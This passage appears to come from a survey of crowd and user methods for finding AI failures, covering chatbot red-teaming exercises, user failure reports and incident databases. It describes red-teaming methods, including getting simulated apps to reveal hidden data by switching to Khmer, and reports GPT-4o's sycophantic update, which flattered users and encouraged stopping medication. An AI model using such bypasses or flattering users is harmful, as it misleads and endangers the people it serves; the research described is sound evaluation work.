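Each participant, human or machine, first saw a text before and after a small automatic change that had led to a confident error. In one film review, a program had replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless". Participants had to suggest a cause that might apply to similar errors. One person wrote that "haphazard can be intentional, vs thoughtless is unplanned". GPT-3.5 suggested that the new adjective changed the impression of the director's skill. Participants then had to propose a different cause that might reveal errors nobody had seen yet. GPT-3.5 proposed that the word "hypocrite" might mislead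 the classifier, because readers could disagree about whether a character was one.

These suggestions are plausible, but they may be wrong about the classifier. The researchers automatically filtered out very short or irrelevant entries, but neither people nor GPT-3.5 checked the other's hypotheses. In a preliminary study, Lippmann and colleagues planted blind spots by hand and showed that their method reduced them. In the main experiment, they had only indirect evidence, a drop in the total number of confident errors after retraining. They cannot tell from this drop which hypotheses were right, and even a wrong one might have led to useful training examples.

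People could check a hypothesis directly. To test the one about "hypocrite", a developer would collect reviews that contain the word, ask workers whether each is positive or negative, and compare the classifier's error rate on these reviews with its rate on all reviews. A clearly higher rate would show a systematic failure, though not that the word itself caused it. To test whether it did, workers could replace the word in each review without changing the meaning, and the developer could see whether the errors disappeared. The language model would generate hypotheses at low cost, and people would provide the correct labels. Lippmann and colleagues suggest combining people and language models for high-stakes uses but did not test this.

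Their results suggest that people can contribute ideas as well as labels. In one test, the classifier had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing. Retraining on people's examples cut its confident errors from 952 to 418, while GPT-3.5's examples cut them only to 851. One participant noticed that changing "June 15" to "John 15" had turned a date into a Bible reference, but GPT-3.5 missed this. GPT-3.5 is an old model, though, and a current one might well have spotted the reference.

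## Testing chatbots and other language models with crowds

A chatbot's answers are harder to judge than an image classifier's labels. If a classifier labels a kitchen as a conference room, almost any worker can confirm the mistake. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a harder case, in which a tester asked a chatbot for a dialogue between three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The chatbot gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drinker an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name, and the tester reported this as racial stereotyping. Nothing in the reply was false, and a judge who did not know Singapore would probably have accepted it.

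A test of a chatbot needs a rule for what counts as a failure and a person or model to apply it. An automated judge (a model that scores another system's outputs) can apply the rule cheaply, but people then have to correct its mistakes.

Testers can also adapt each message to the chatbot's earlier replies, whereas each submission in the web-page game stood alone. Two people with the same goal will rarely have the same conversation. The chatbot may also answer the same message differently the next time, so a failure that one tester saw may not recur.

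A written reply has no single confidence score like the one a classifier gives its label. The large human tests of chatbots count failures regardless of the model's confidence, so they don't separate unknown unknowns from other errors.

Developers call this kind of testing red teaming. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) trace the term to Cold War military simulations, in which a red team attacked and a blue team defended.

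### Writing inputs that fool the model

Before chatbots became common, researchers asked crowds to write inputs that a language model would get wrong and then retrained the model on them. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) calls this "Trick the Model".

The best-known example is Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Workers read a passage and wrote a statement to fit an assigned answer, trying to make the model choose a different one. If it did, other workers checked that the assigned answer was correct. The researchers trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. In 2021, Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, a website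 that used the same process for several language tasks.

A model trained on inputs written to fool it might only get better at inputs of that kind. Kaushik and colleagues tested this for question answering in 2021. They randomly assigned some workers to write questions that a model would get wrong and others to write questions with no model involved. Models trained on the first set usually did better on other deliberately difficult questions, but worse on a varied collection of questions from other sources.

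Wallace and colleagues (2022) found a clearer benefit from running the loop longer. After 20 rounds of natural language inference, models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary examples, measured on a test set curated by experts. The workers wrote about only a small set of passages, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of text. A developer who retrains on such data should still test the new model on ordinary inputs.

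### Anthropic's study with crowd workers

The AI company Anthropic ran one of the first large tests of chatbots with a crowd. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 workers in the United States, 307 of them through Mechanical Turk. The researchers instructed them to "make the AI behave badly" in an open-ended conversation. Workers chose topics within their own tolerance for unpleasant material and wrote a short plan before starting. They earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations.

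At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a bad reply and produced data for training a model to score harmfulness. The researchers did not define "harmful". At the end of the conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The crowd workers produced 38,961 conversations and rated about 35% of them as successful. To check these ratings, three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the worker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Among the reviewers alone it was 0.55. The researchers call this poor to fair agreement, so the 35% is a rough figure.

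About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the conversations. Some workers reused a template and changed a word or two each time, because the pay rewarded speed. No worker tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained on code, and Anthropic's staff found kinds of failure that were missing from the workers' data. Workers sometimes asked about subjects such as weapons or chemistry, and they and the reviewers may not have known whether the answers were dangerous.

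The comparison between models is more reliable, because the researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were testing. One model had a long prompt of example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. In earlier work, this prompt had reduced offensive output on a fixed set of test inputs, but the crowd found it no harder to get such output from this model than from a plain one. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed inputs may have been an easier test than people who adapt their inputs.

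The hardest system to provoke generated 16 replies at a time and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. It often resisted provocation by being evasive. The exercise did not count an unhelpful answer as a failure, so a chatbot could score well by avoiding the question.

### The public exercise at DEF CON

At DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, 2,244 people tested eight language models over two and a half days in August 2023, according to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. Participants chose from 21 challenges, each with its own short definition of failure. In one, they had to get a model to make a mathematical mistake, and in another, to produce a contradiction that an independent third party could understand. In several, they had to get a model to give false information that a grader could check on Wikipedia.

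Participants submitted a conversation when they thought they had met a challenge, and graders accepted or rejected it. A trial event had shown that one person could do a first sort of the submissions, but that final grades needed more than one person. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an organiser recalls being unable to grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background. The trial needed about one grader for every five participants.

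The 17,469 conversations at DEF CON led to 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. That is 42%, although the slides report 45.39%. The slides give no measure of agreement between graders.

Acceptance rates varied greatly by challenge. ITPro Today reported 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography and 20% for excusing human rights violations. Many factual errors followed from a mistaken assumption in the question. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when one participant asked about the effects of its being the world's biggest, the chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. An ordinary user who made the same mistake could get a similar answer.

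The overall rate also depends on which challenges people chose and on their skill. The credit card challenge, in which the model held a hidden number, drew 2,350 conversations, while a challenge about misinformation on citizens' rights drew 275. Graders accepted 58 of the 72 submissions from the three winners.

Long conversations did not necessarily help. In 15 of the challenges, accepted conversations were shorter on average than rejected ones. AI Village advises future organisers to limit the number of turns in easy or objective challenges, so that participants try different openings instead of spending a dozen turns on one.

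The red-teaming exercise at DEF CON 31 was poorly suited to ranking the eight models. According to the organisers' report, reprinted in part in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the data did not identify the vendors. Some had supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete systems with extra safety layers. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that the 2024 event at DEF CON imitated a realistic evaluation of a language model instead of collecting one-off prompts.

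### Assigning testers a topic and a group

Testers who choose for themselves tend to crowd into the same areas. Weidinger and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to spread them out. In their STAR method, a program fills in a template to produce different instructions for each conversation. It sets up to five things:

- the rule that the chatbot should break
- how hard the tester should push
- the situation to imitate, such as looking up information
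- a topic, which the tester chooses before starting
- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group defined by race, gender or both

In January 2024, 225 testers in the United States held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. Two people judged each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their choice in writing. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings.

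Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the judges usually belonged to the group in question, but the researchers also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison. Group members found a broken rule in 45% of cases and outsiders in about 39%, according to the paper's tables, though its main text gives 30% for outsiders. The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Testers who belonged to the group were no better than others at making the model fail.

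Agreement was again moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no ratings. Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules. For instance, judges differed over whether a fictional story containing a stereotype "promotes" it. Written explanations let the researchers find such unclear wording, which they could not have found from votes alone.

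Because the program drew the instructions at random, the researchers could also compare groups afterwards. The model was no more likely to produce stereotypes about one race than another, or about one gender than another, but it was more likely to produce them about women of colour than about white men. Open-ended testing might never have produced enough conversations about each combination of race and gender to show this.

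Weidinger and colleagues then sorted sample conversations from STAR, Anthropic's study and DEF CON into 20 topics, along with conversations that ordinary users had flagged as bad. STAR's conversations clustered around race, gender and medicine, as the instructions were meant to ensure. Conversations from the open-ended exercises also clustered, but around subjects such as crime and passwords that nobody had chosen as main targets.

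None of the three tests looked much like ordinary use. One topic, advice and recommendations, made up 30% of the conversations that users flagged but no more than 1.3% of any test. Another topic, images and software, contained 426 flagged conversations and none from STAR. Part of the gap comes from the test interface, which did not allow testers to upload documents. Still, a developer who relied on these tests would have missed many of the failures that users reported without being asked.

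### Exercises run by governments

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency behind the example of the three prisoners, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They first decided which biases to look for. Indian participants asked to include caste bias, and Vietnamese participants asked to include prejudice against young people, since age commands respect in Vietnam. A widely used set of bias questions written for the United States has no category for caste.

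Participants were told to write as ordinary users would and to send no more than three messages. They earned more points for needing fewer messages, and bonuses for covering several kinds of bias and for trying new approaches. The bonuses gave them a reason to move on from a weakness they had already found.

Participants flagged 2,209 replies, and trained judges accepted 1,335 (60%). In an online round the following month, 308 people flagged 3,104 replies, and judges accepted 61%.

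In the first round, judges accepted 49.2% of the English replies and 67.2% of those in other languages. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English, but adds that participants' command of each language may have affected the result. Differences between judges may have affected it too, since agency staff graded the English replies and each country's appointed judge graded the rest, with acceptance rates varying widely between countries.

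Judges also found it difficult to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful". When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, the chatbot suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged the reply for leaving out other regions, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region. IMDA recommends clearer guidance on such cases and more than one judge per language.

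The agency avoided this problem in its next exercise by choosing a failure that could be identified without relying on judges' opinions. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes seven challenges in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to get simulated apps to reveal protected data. IMDA recruited people with backgrounds in AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics, among other fields. An attempt succeeded if the participant obtained a valid "flag", a piece of hidden text. The initial summary does not include the total number of successes.

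The summary does report that an app could protect its data in one attempt and reveal it in another with the same message. One participant needed more than an hour to get the data in English but got it at once in Khmer. This is a single case, but GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that the full study also found the weakness more pronounced in regional languages. Hidden text makes grading easy, but the method cannot test for stereotypes or bad advice, which a person still has to judge.

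In the largest of these exercises, in March and April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan tested 22 models that could take actions as well as talk. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and the organisers paid $171,800 in prizes.

### Why the success rates cannot be compared

| Exercise | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
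| Anthropic, 2022 | All conversations, rated by the workers who held them | about 35% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Conversations that participants chose to submit | 42% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | All conversations | 15% |
| STAR, 2024 | Conversations about an assigned group, judged by its members | 45% |
| Singapore, 2024, in person | Replies that participants chose to flag | 60% |
| UK and Gray Swan, 2025 | All attempts | 3.4% |

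The two rates for DEF CON are based on the same conversations and the same 2,702 accepted failures, but one divides the failures by the number of conversations and the other by the number of submissions. Suppose testers hold 100 conversations with a chatbot and submit 40, of which judges accept 20. The success rate is 20% per conversation and 50% per submission. If the testers had submitted only their 20 clearest cases and judges had accepted 18, the rate per submission would have been 90%, with no change in the chatbot.

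The exercises also counted different things as failures. An arithmetic error earned points at DEF CON but would have mattered little in Anthropic's study. Singapore's participants in 2024 had to behave like ordinary users, whereas Anthropic's workers tried to provoke the model. The models, the skill of the testers and the strictness of the judges also differed. A drop from 42% in one exercise to 3.4% in another therefore does not show that chatbots improved.

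To learn which of two models fails less, a developer should test both in one exercise, under the same rules, with testers assigned at random and unaware of which model they have. Even then, as with the web-page game, the result does not measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

### People and automated testers

A language model can also test another model by writing messages to it. An automated judge or a simpler program usually checks whether the reply is a failure.

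The obvious reason to replace human testers is cost. At Mechanical Turk rates, Anthropic's 38,961 conversations would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000 before anyone reviewed them. The STAR exercise took 3,236 hours of paid work, or about 23 minutes per conversation, and judging took slightly more than half of that time. Replacing the testers would therefore have saved less than half the labour if people had still judged every conversation. Using GPT-3.5 produced a large saving in Lippmann and colleagues' experiment, but for a different task, explaining errors and writing training examples.

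Automated testers can also make far more attempts than people, so the number of failures they find depends heavily on how long somebody runs them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that people in open competitions range from beginners to experts, so their average success rate is a misleading benchmark.

Training makes an automated tester succeed more often. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a trained tester succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it was trained on, compared with 34% for an untrained one. On unfamiliar kinds of goal, the rates were 29% and 21%. The trained tester's successes were also slightly less varied on average. Adding a reward for variety sometimes helped, but it made training unstable, and some runs produced very poor testers.

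Players in the web-page game similarly returned to weaknesses that had already earned them rewards. Rewarding success gives both people and programs a reason to repeat themselves. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore argues for tracking how varied an automated tester's attempts are, as well as how often they succeed. Tracking variety would also be useful for human testers, since 50 workers wrote most of Anthropic's data.

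The novelty of the tests depends largely on who decides what to look for. Alvarado Garcia and Oguine (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate sets of test inputs. When considering risk, these practitioners tended to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. An automated tester that takes its goals from such a set will have the same gaps, however many messages it writes. The experts in Singapore added caste and prejudice against the young before sending any messages. But hiring people does not guarantee new ideas, as the missing requests for code in Anthropic's study show.

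Weidinger and colleagues suggest having automated tools work through many combinations of instructions while people define the risks and examine the unclear cases. To find out whether this works better than using either tools or people alone, researchers would have to test all three approaches with the same chatbot, budget and definition of failure. The judges should not know whether a person or a program wrote the messages, and they should count variations on one weakness as a single failure.

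## Collecting failure reports from the users of deployed systems

The users of a deployed system often notice failures that developers' tests and formal audits have missed. They bring inputs that nobody thought to put in a test set, and they know what they wanted from the system. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos et al., 2021) mentions a product team that had spent months finding and reducing racial and gender biases in an image captioning system. The team learned only after the launch that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

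A failure report is a user's free-text description of how or why a system failed on one case. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (Cabrera, Druck and colleagues, 2021) describes how a developer could use hundreds of these reports to find systematic failures.

### From a sentence to a tested hypothesis

Their example is a system at passport control that checks whether travellers have taken off their glasses. The developer adds a text box to each photo kiosk so that travellers can report mistakes. The airport is imaginary, but the researchers built the detector and trained it on more than 160,000 photographs of celebrities. It was over 99% accurate overall.

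The reports came from Mechanical Turk workers instead of travellers. Each worker saw three photographs that the detector had got wrong and, for each, wrote a sentence about why it might have failed. One worker blamed rimless, reflective glasses. The task took about five minutes and paid $1. The researchers collected 163 reports.

The best question to ask depends on the system. A yes-or-no detector's mistakes are obvious, so it is more useful to ask why they happened. For a second system, which wrote captions for photographs, the researchers asked how the caption was wrong. The 55 reports showed, among other things, that the system often wrongly described standing dogs as having a frisbee.

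Reading thousands of sentences would take a developer a long time, so the researchers built a program called Deblinder to help. The process has five steps:

1. The program extracts key phrases from the reports and counts how many reports mention each one.
2. It places the phrases on a map according to their meaning, so "frames" is near "rims" and "helmet" is near "hat". Common phrases appear larger.
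3. The developer reads the reports behind a phrase and gathers those that seem to describe the same weakness. They become the evidence for a hypothesis, such as "the detector misses glasses with clear frames".
4. The developer tests the hypothesis. One way is to search the web for more photographs of people in clear frames and run the detector on them. Another is to darken the frames in a photograph and see whether the answer changes.
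5. If the hypothesis holds, the developer collects more photographs of this kind and retrains the detector.

### Why one report proves little

A single bug report can be enough to fix a fault in ordinary software. The report lists the steps that trigger the fault, often with a record of what the code was doing when it failed. A programmer can repeat the steps, find the faulty code and correct it.

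An error in a trained model can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and an error on one photograph may be a fluke. Users who report an error are also guessing at its cause. Cabrera and colleagues point out that people might blame clear frames when the real problem is that the glasses sit low on the face.

Even many reports can mislead, because they cover only the errors. Suppose the detector makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 photographs, and travellers mention clear frames when reporting 300 of those mistakes. If 30,000 travellers wore clear frames, the detector failed on 1% of them, which is its overall error rate. If only 3,000 did, it failed on 10%, which is a systematic failure. The reports would be identical in both cases, so the developer also needs either to know how many travellers wore clear frames or to test the detector on new photographs.

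Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn this comparison into a statistical test for whether a system harms one group of people more than others. It relies on the inequality:

relative risk ≥ (share of reports / share of users) / b

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. The number b, which allows for groups that complain more readily, is the most by which the group's ratio of reports to actual harms could exceed the average ratio.

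For example, if a group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants and files 35% of the reports, the first ratio is 1.75. If the group over-reports by at most 25%, b is 1.25, and its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. But if the group might report twice as readily as average, the bound falls to 0.875, and the reports are no longer evidence that the group's risk is above average. The developer cannot determine b from the reports alone, and has to assume a value or measure it separately.

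The test runs continuously as reports arrive and corrects for checking many groups. On mortgage and vaccine data, it identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data originally used to find them.

### Ten practitioners and a retrained detector

Cabrera and colleagues gave the 163 reports to 10 people with at least three years' experience in machine learning, eight of them doctoral students. In sessions of up to an hour, seven participants concluded that the detector had trouble with thin, clear or rimless glasses. Five suspected that it had trouble with dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected the same of covered eyes. This agreement suggests that Deblinder makes common complaints easy to find, but since everyone worked from the same reports, it doesn't show that these were the detector's worst weaknesses.

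The researchers then collected 673 photographs of cases named in the most common hypotheses, such as people with clear frames or covered faces, and added them to training sets of different sizes. For comparison, they added 644 ordinary web photographs of people with and without glasses, or 600 more photographs from the original collection. The targeted photographs gave the best results at almost every size. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, probably because a few hundred photographs make little difference among tens of thousands. The ordinary web photographs also gave better results than those from the original collection, so part of the gain came from using a new source.

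The practitioners thought failure reports would work best where people can understand the input and see the output. Most people can judge a caption, but few could explain an error in financial data. Radiologists might still write useful reports about a system that reads x-rays. One participant worked on a product that chained several models together, so a report could not show which model was at fault. Three others were unsure how specific a hypothesis should be, such as whether to test "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face".

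The study is also limited because the workers saw only errors that the researchers had already found by comparing the detector's answers with correct labels. It shows that people can describe known errors, but it does not show whether users would report errors that a test set misses.

### Who sends reports

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025) studied user reports about an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Doctors in a large US hospital system could type comments about each draft into the scribe's app.

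Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe for 50,123 appointments and commented on 467 of them, or 0.93%. 415 of the doctors never commented, and one sent 151 comments, about a third of the total.

Even so few comments revealed serious problems. Software grouped them by topic, and the researchers removed the groups that had nothing to do with safety. Of the remaining 390 comments, 72 concerned medication, including reports of wrong doses and misspelled drug names. Some doctors reported that the scribe had recorded conditions that patients did not have.

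The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine and seems to reflect one specialist who commented often. The scribe may be especially bad at sleep medicine, or that doctor may be more willing to comment. Silence from the other doctors is also ambiguous, because they may have corrected the notes without telling anyone. The hospital could check for such corrections by comparing each draft with the final note.

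### Feedback buttons and the GPT-4o update

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating replies. Clicking one takes less effort than writing a sentence, but a click is a weak report. A thumbs-down could mean that the reply was false, rude, too long, or true but unwelcome. A thumbs-up means that the user liked the reply, which could still be bad advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such ratings contributed to a failure in GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

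The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI initially thought that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before the launch, and the tests it did run generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI later described this decision as "the wrong call". User approval had thus counted in the update's favour both in training and in the decision to release it.

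OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Users helped expose the problem. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how people posted examples on social media, including replies that encouraged users to stop taking their medication. These posts showed what was wrong with the replies, which could not be learned from the ratings.

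OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

### Audits by users

Some users investigate a failure after noticing it. Shen and colleagues collected 15 examples of this practice, which they call "everyday algorithm auditing". In one, a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only him. Other users posted their own test pictures and compared results. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

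Shen and colleagues describe a pattern in which someone notices a problem and draws attention to it, others test possible explanations, and ideally the company fixes it. This is easier when users can talk to one another. On Booking.com, users who distrusted the hotel ratings had few ways to communicate and mostly acted alone. The researchers found their examples through their own knowledge, the news and social media, so they probably missed many audits that attracted no attention.

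In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a website to support such audits of image generators. Users can compare the pictures from two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to the much better-quality pictures of "Indian people". Users then fill in a form describing what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

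In a trial, 45 university students wrote 164 reports. The website showed them which topics others had neglected, but race and gender still accounted for 69% of the labels for affected groups. Students who viewed more of the website's examples of known problems reported more problems per prompt, though many of their reports were close variations on the examples. The students tried about five sets of prompts for every report, so a company that paid only for reports would leave much of the work unpaid.

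Deng and colleagues then asked 84 crowd workers whether they could understand why each report's author found the pictures harmful, and on average about 80% could. Most workers could not understand a few of the reports, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that these authors belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the workers. If so, a company that kept only the reports a majority understood would lose some of the knowledge it wanted from users. Ten industry practitioners found the reports useful, but the study did not test whether they led to a better model.

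*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) adds AI agents to the process. The agents suggest prompts, point out possible failures, draft reports and combine the findings of many users. They could save users a lot of effort, but their suggestions might narrow users' search for failures, as WeAudit's examples sometimes did.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases of harm involving AI, mostly from news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that these databases capture only a fraction of the harm. They over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harms.

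The number of entries also depends on how readily people report harm and how much they use AI. If harm doubles while use triples, the average harm per use falls by a third, even though the database may show twice as many incidents.

Entries can also differ greatly in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm by US users or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because some of the 2025 entries summarised many cases. The researchers therefore estimate harm and use separately before comparing years. They give no answer if the plausible range for either is wider than a factor of 100.

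According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a reporting system has to specify which events count, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific laws requiring developers to report incidents only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The EU rules cover serious incidents but do not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. The two state laws cover only catastrophes, security breaches and losses of control at a few leading developers.

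### Reporting to several developers, and bounties

One flaw may affect chatbots from several companies, but there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Most forms had a field for the model's name but none specifically for its version or the product through which the person used it, details that developers need to fix the problem.

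Longpre and colleagues designed a single form for reporting flaws, with up to 30 fields, six of them required. The user says whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. The user can send the finished report to several developers, databases and security agencies at once. The researchers consulted 49 experts on the design but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

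In 2021 Twitter ran a contest that offered bounties, or rewards, for reporting biases in its image-cropping software. Bounties for AI systems often concern security instead. Google's AI programme and the forms that OpenAI and Anthropic offer through the platforms Bugcrowd and HackerOne accept only reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI has a separate form for harmful content, and Google also handles such complaints outside its programme. A user who noticed that GPT-4o had become too flattering would probably not have qualified for a security bounty.

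Companies also tend to deal with bounty reports one at a time. Dai, Raji and colleagues instead propose collecting reports about one system continuously and acting when a pattern emerges. They base the idea on the US reporting system for vaccine side effects. Doctors had noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after Covid-19 vaccination, and analysis of the accumulated reports later helped show that younger men were at higher risk. The researchers knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

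What happens to failure reports depends partly on who collects them. A developer can use them to fix its own model, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them secret. An outside organisation can publish the findings but has to rely on the developer to fix the model. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching and found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed the algorithm as a result.

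### Failures that users cannot see

People can report only the errors they recognise. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may not notice a false answer. A rejected loan applicant does not know how the bank treated similar people, so discrimination may be invisible in any single case. A traveller who gets through passport control with glasses on has little reason to complain.

A failure may also affect people who don't use the system. If an AI scribe records the wrong dose, the patient could suffer, but only the doctor can comment in the app. Dai, Raji and colleagues therefore suggest that some reporting systems also accept reports from users' friends and families. They mention Reddit threads about people who developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, in some cases over several weeks. A partner can see that something is wrong even if the user approves of every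 reply.

Social media can reveal some of these problems, but posts spread when they are funny or shocking, and a failure that affects a small group may attract little attention. Researchers can look for quieter trends by analysing posts in bulk, as *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) does. According to Dai and colleagues, the paper found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and that analysts could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. But analysts cannot tell from such posts how common this use was or whether the new model caused the increase.

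Developers also have to examine cases without complaints to find failures that nobody reports. The hospital, for example, could have doctors check a random sample of the scribe's drafts against recordings of the appointments. This would also let the hospital estimate how often the scribe makes mistakes, which it cannot do from the 467 comments.

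## Naming what an image classifier relies on

Users who report a failure can only guess at its cause, and they have no reason to report a correct answer that rests on the wrong clue. For example, a classifier might recognise ambulances by the orange stripes on their sides, and nobody would notice until it misclassified an ambulance without stripes. *What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) presented SECA (SEmantic Concept extraction and Analysis), a system that finds such clues and puts them into words. It explains how a classifier treats a whole class of images, such as everything it labels an ambulance. SECA carries out much of the interpretability half of the proposal that Jie Yang, one of the paper's co-authors, had made with Gadiraju.

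### From highlighted pixels to a table

SECA needs a trained classifier and a sample of images, each with the label the classifier gave it. The process has five steps:

1. A program makes a saliency map for each image. It uses a method called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of the image, measures how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel in each copy, and averages the results.
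2. Crowd workers see the image and its map. They draw a box around each highlighted thing they recognise, name it in one word, and add attributes such as its colour or texture. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues later reused this task in their own system.
3. A program corrects the spelling and merges words with similar meanings, so "belly" joins "stomach". It makes some mistakes. It grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words for network equipment.
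4. The program builds a table with a row for each image and a column for each concept.
5. Statistical tools look for concepts that are associated with the classifier's labels.

Three rows of the table might look like this:

| Image | Stripe | Orange stripe | Flashing light | Chassis | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ambulance |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | van |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | van |

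A 0 means nobody named the concept in a highlighted area, though the object may still be somewhere in the photograph. Colours also have their own columns, so a developer can check whether stripes, the colour orange or the two together best match the label.

### Measuring the association

SECA measures how closely a concept is associated with the labels using Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)))

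Here *n* is the number of images, and *r* and *c* are the numbers of rows and columns in a table that counts how often the concept occurs with each label. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far those counts are from those expected if the concept and the label were unrelated.

Suppose the classifier labels 150 images as ambulances and 150 as vans, and workers name stripes in the highlighted areas of 90 ambulances and 15 vans. If stripes were unrelated to the label, the 105 images with stripes would be expected to split evenly, with 52.5 in each group. For each of the four counts (ambulances and vans, with and without stripes), χ² adds the squared difference from the expected count, divided by the expected count. The total is 26.8 + 26.8 + 14.4 + 14.4, or about 82. Both *r* and *c* are 2, so V is √(82 / 300), or about 0.52.

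V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is perfect. It does not indicate the direction of the association. V would be the same if the stripes had been on 90 vans and 15 ambulances, so a developer also has to look at the counts.

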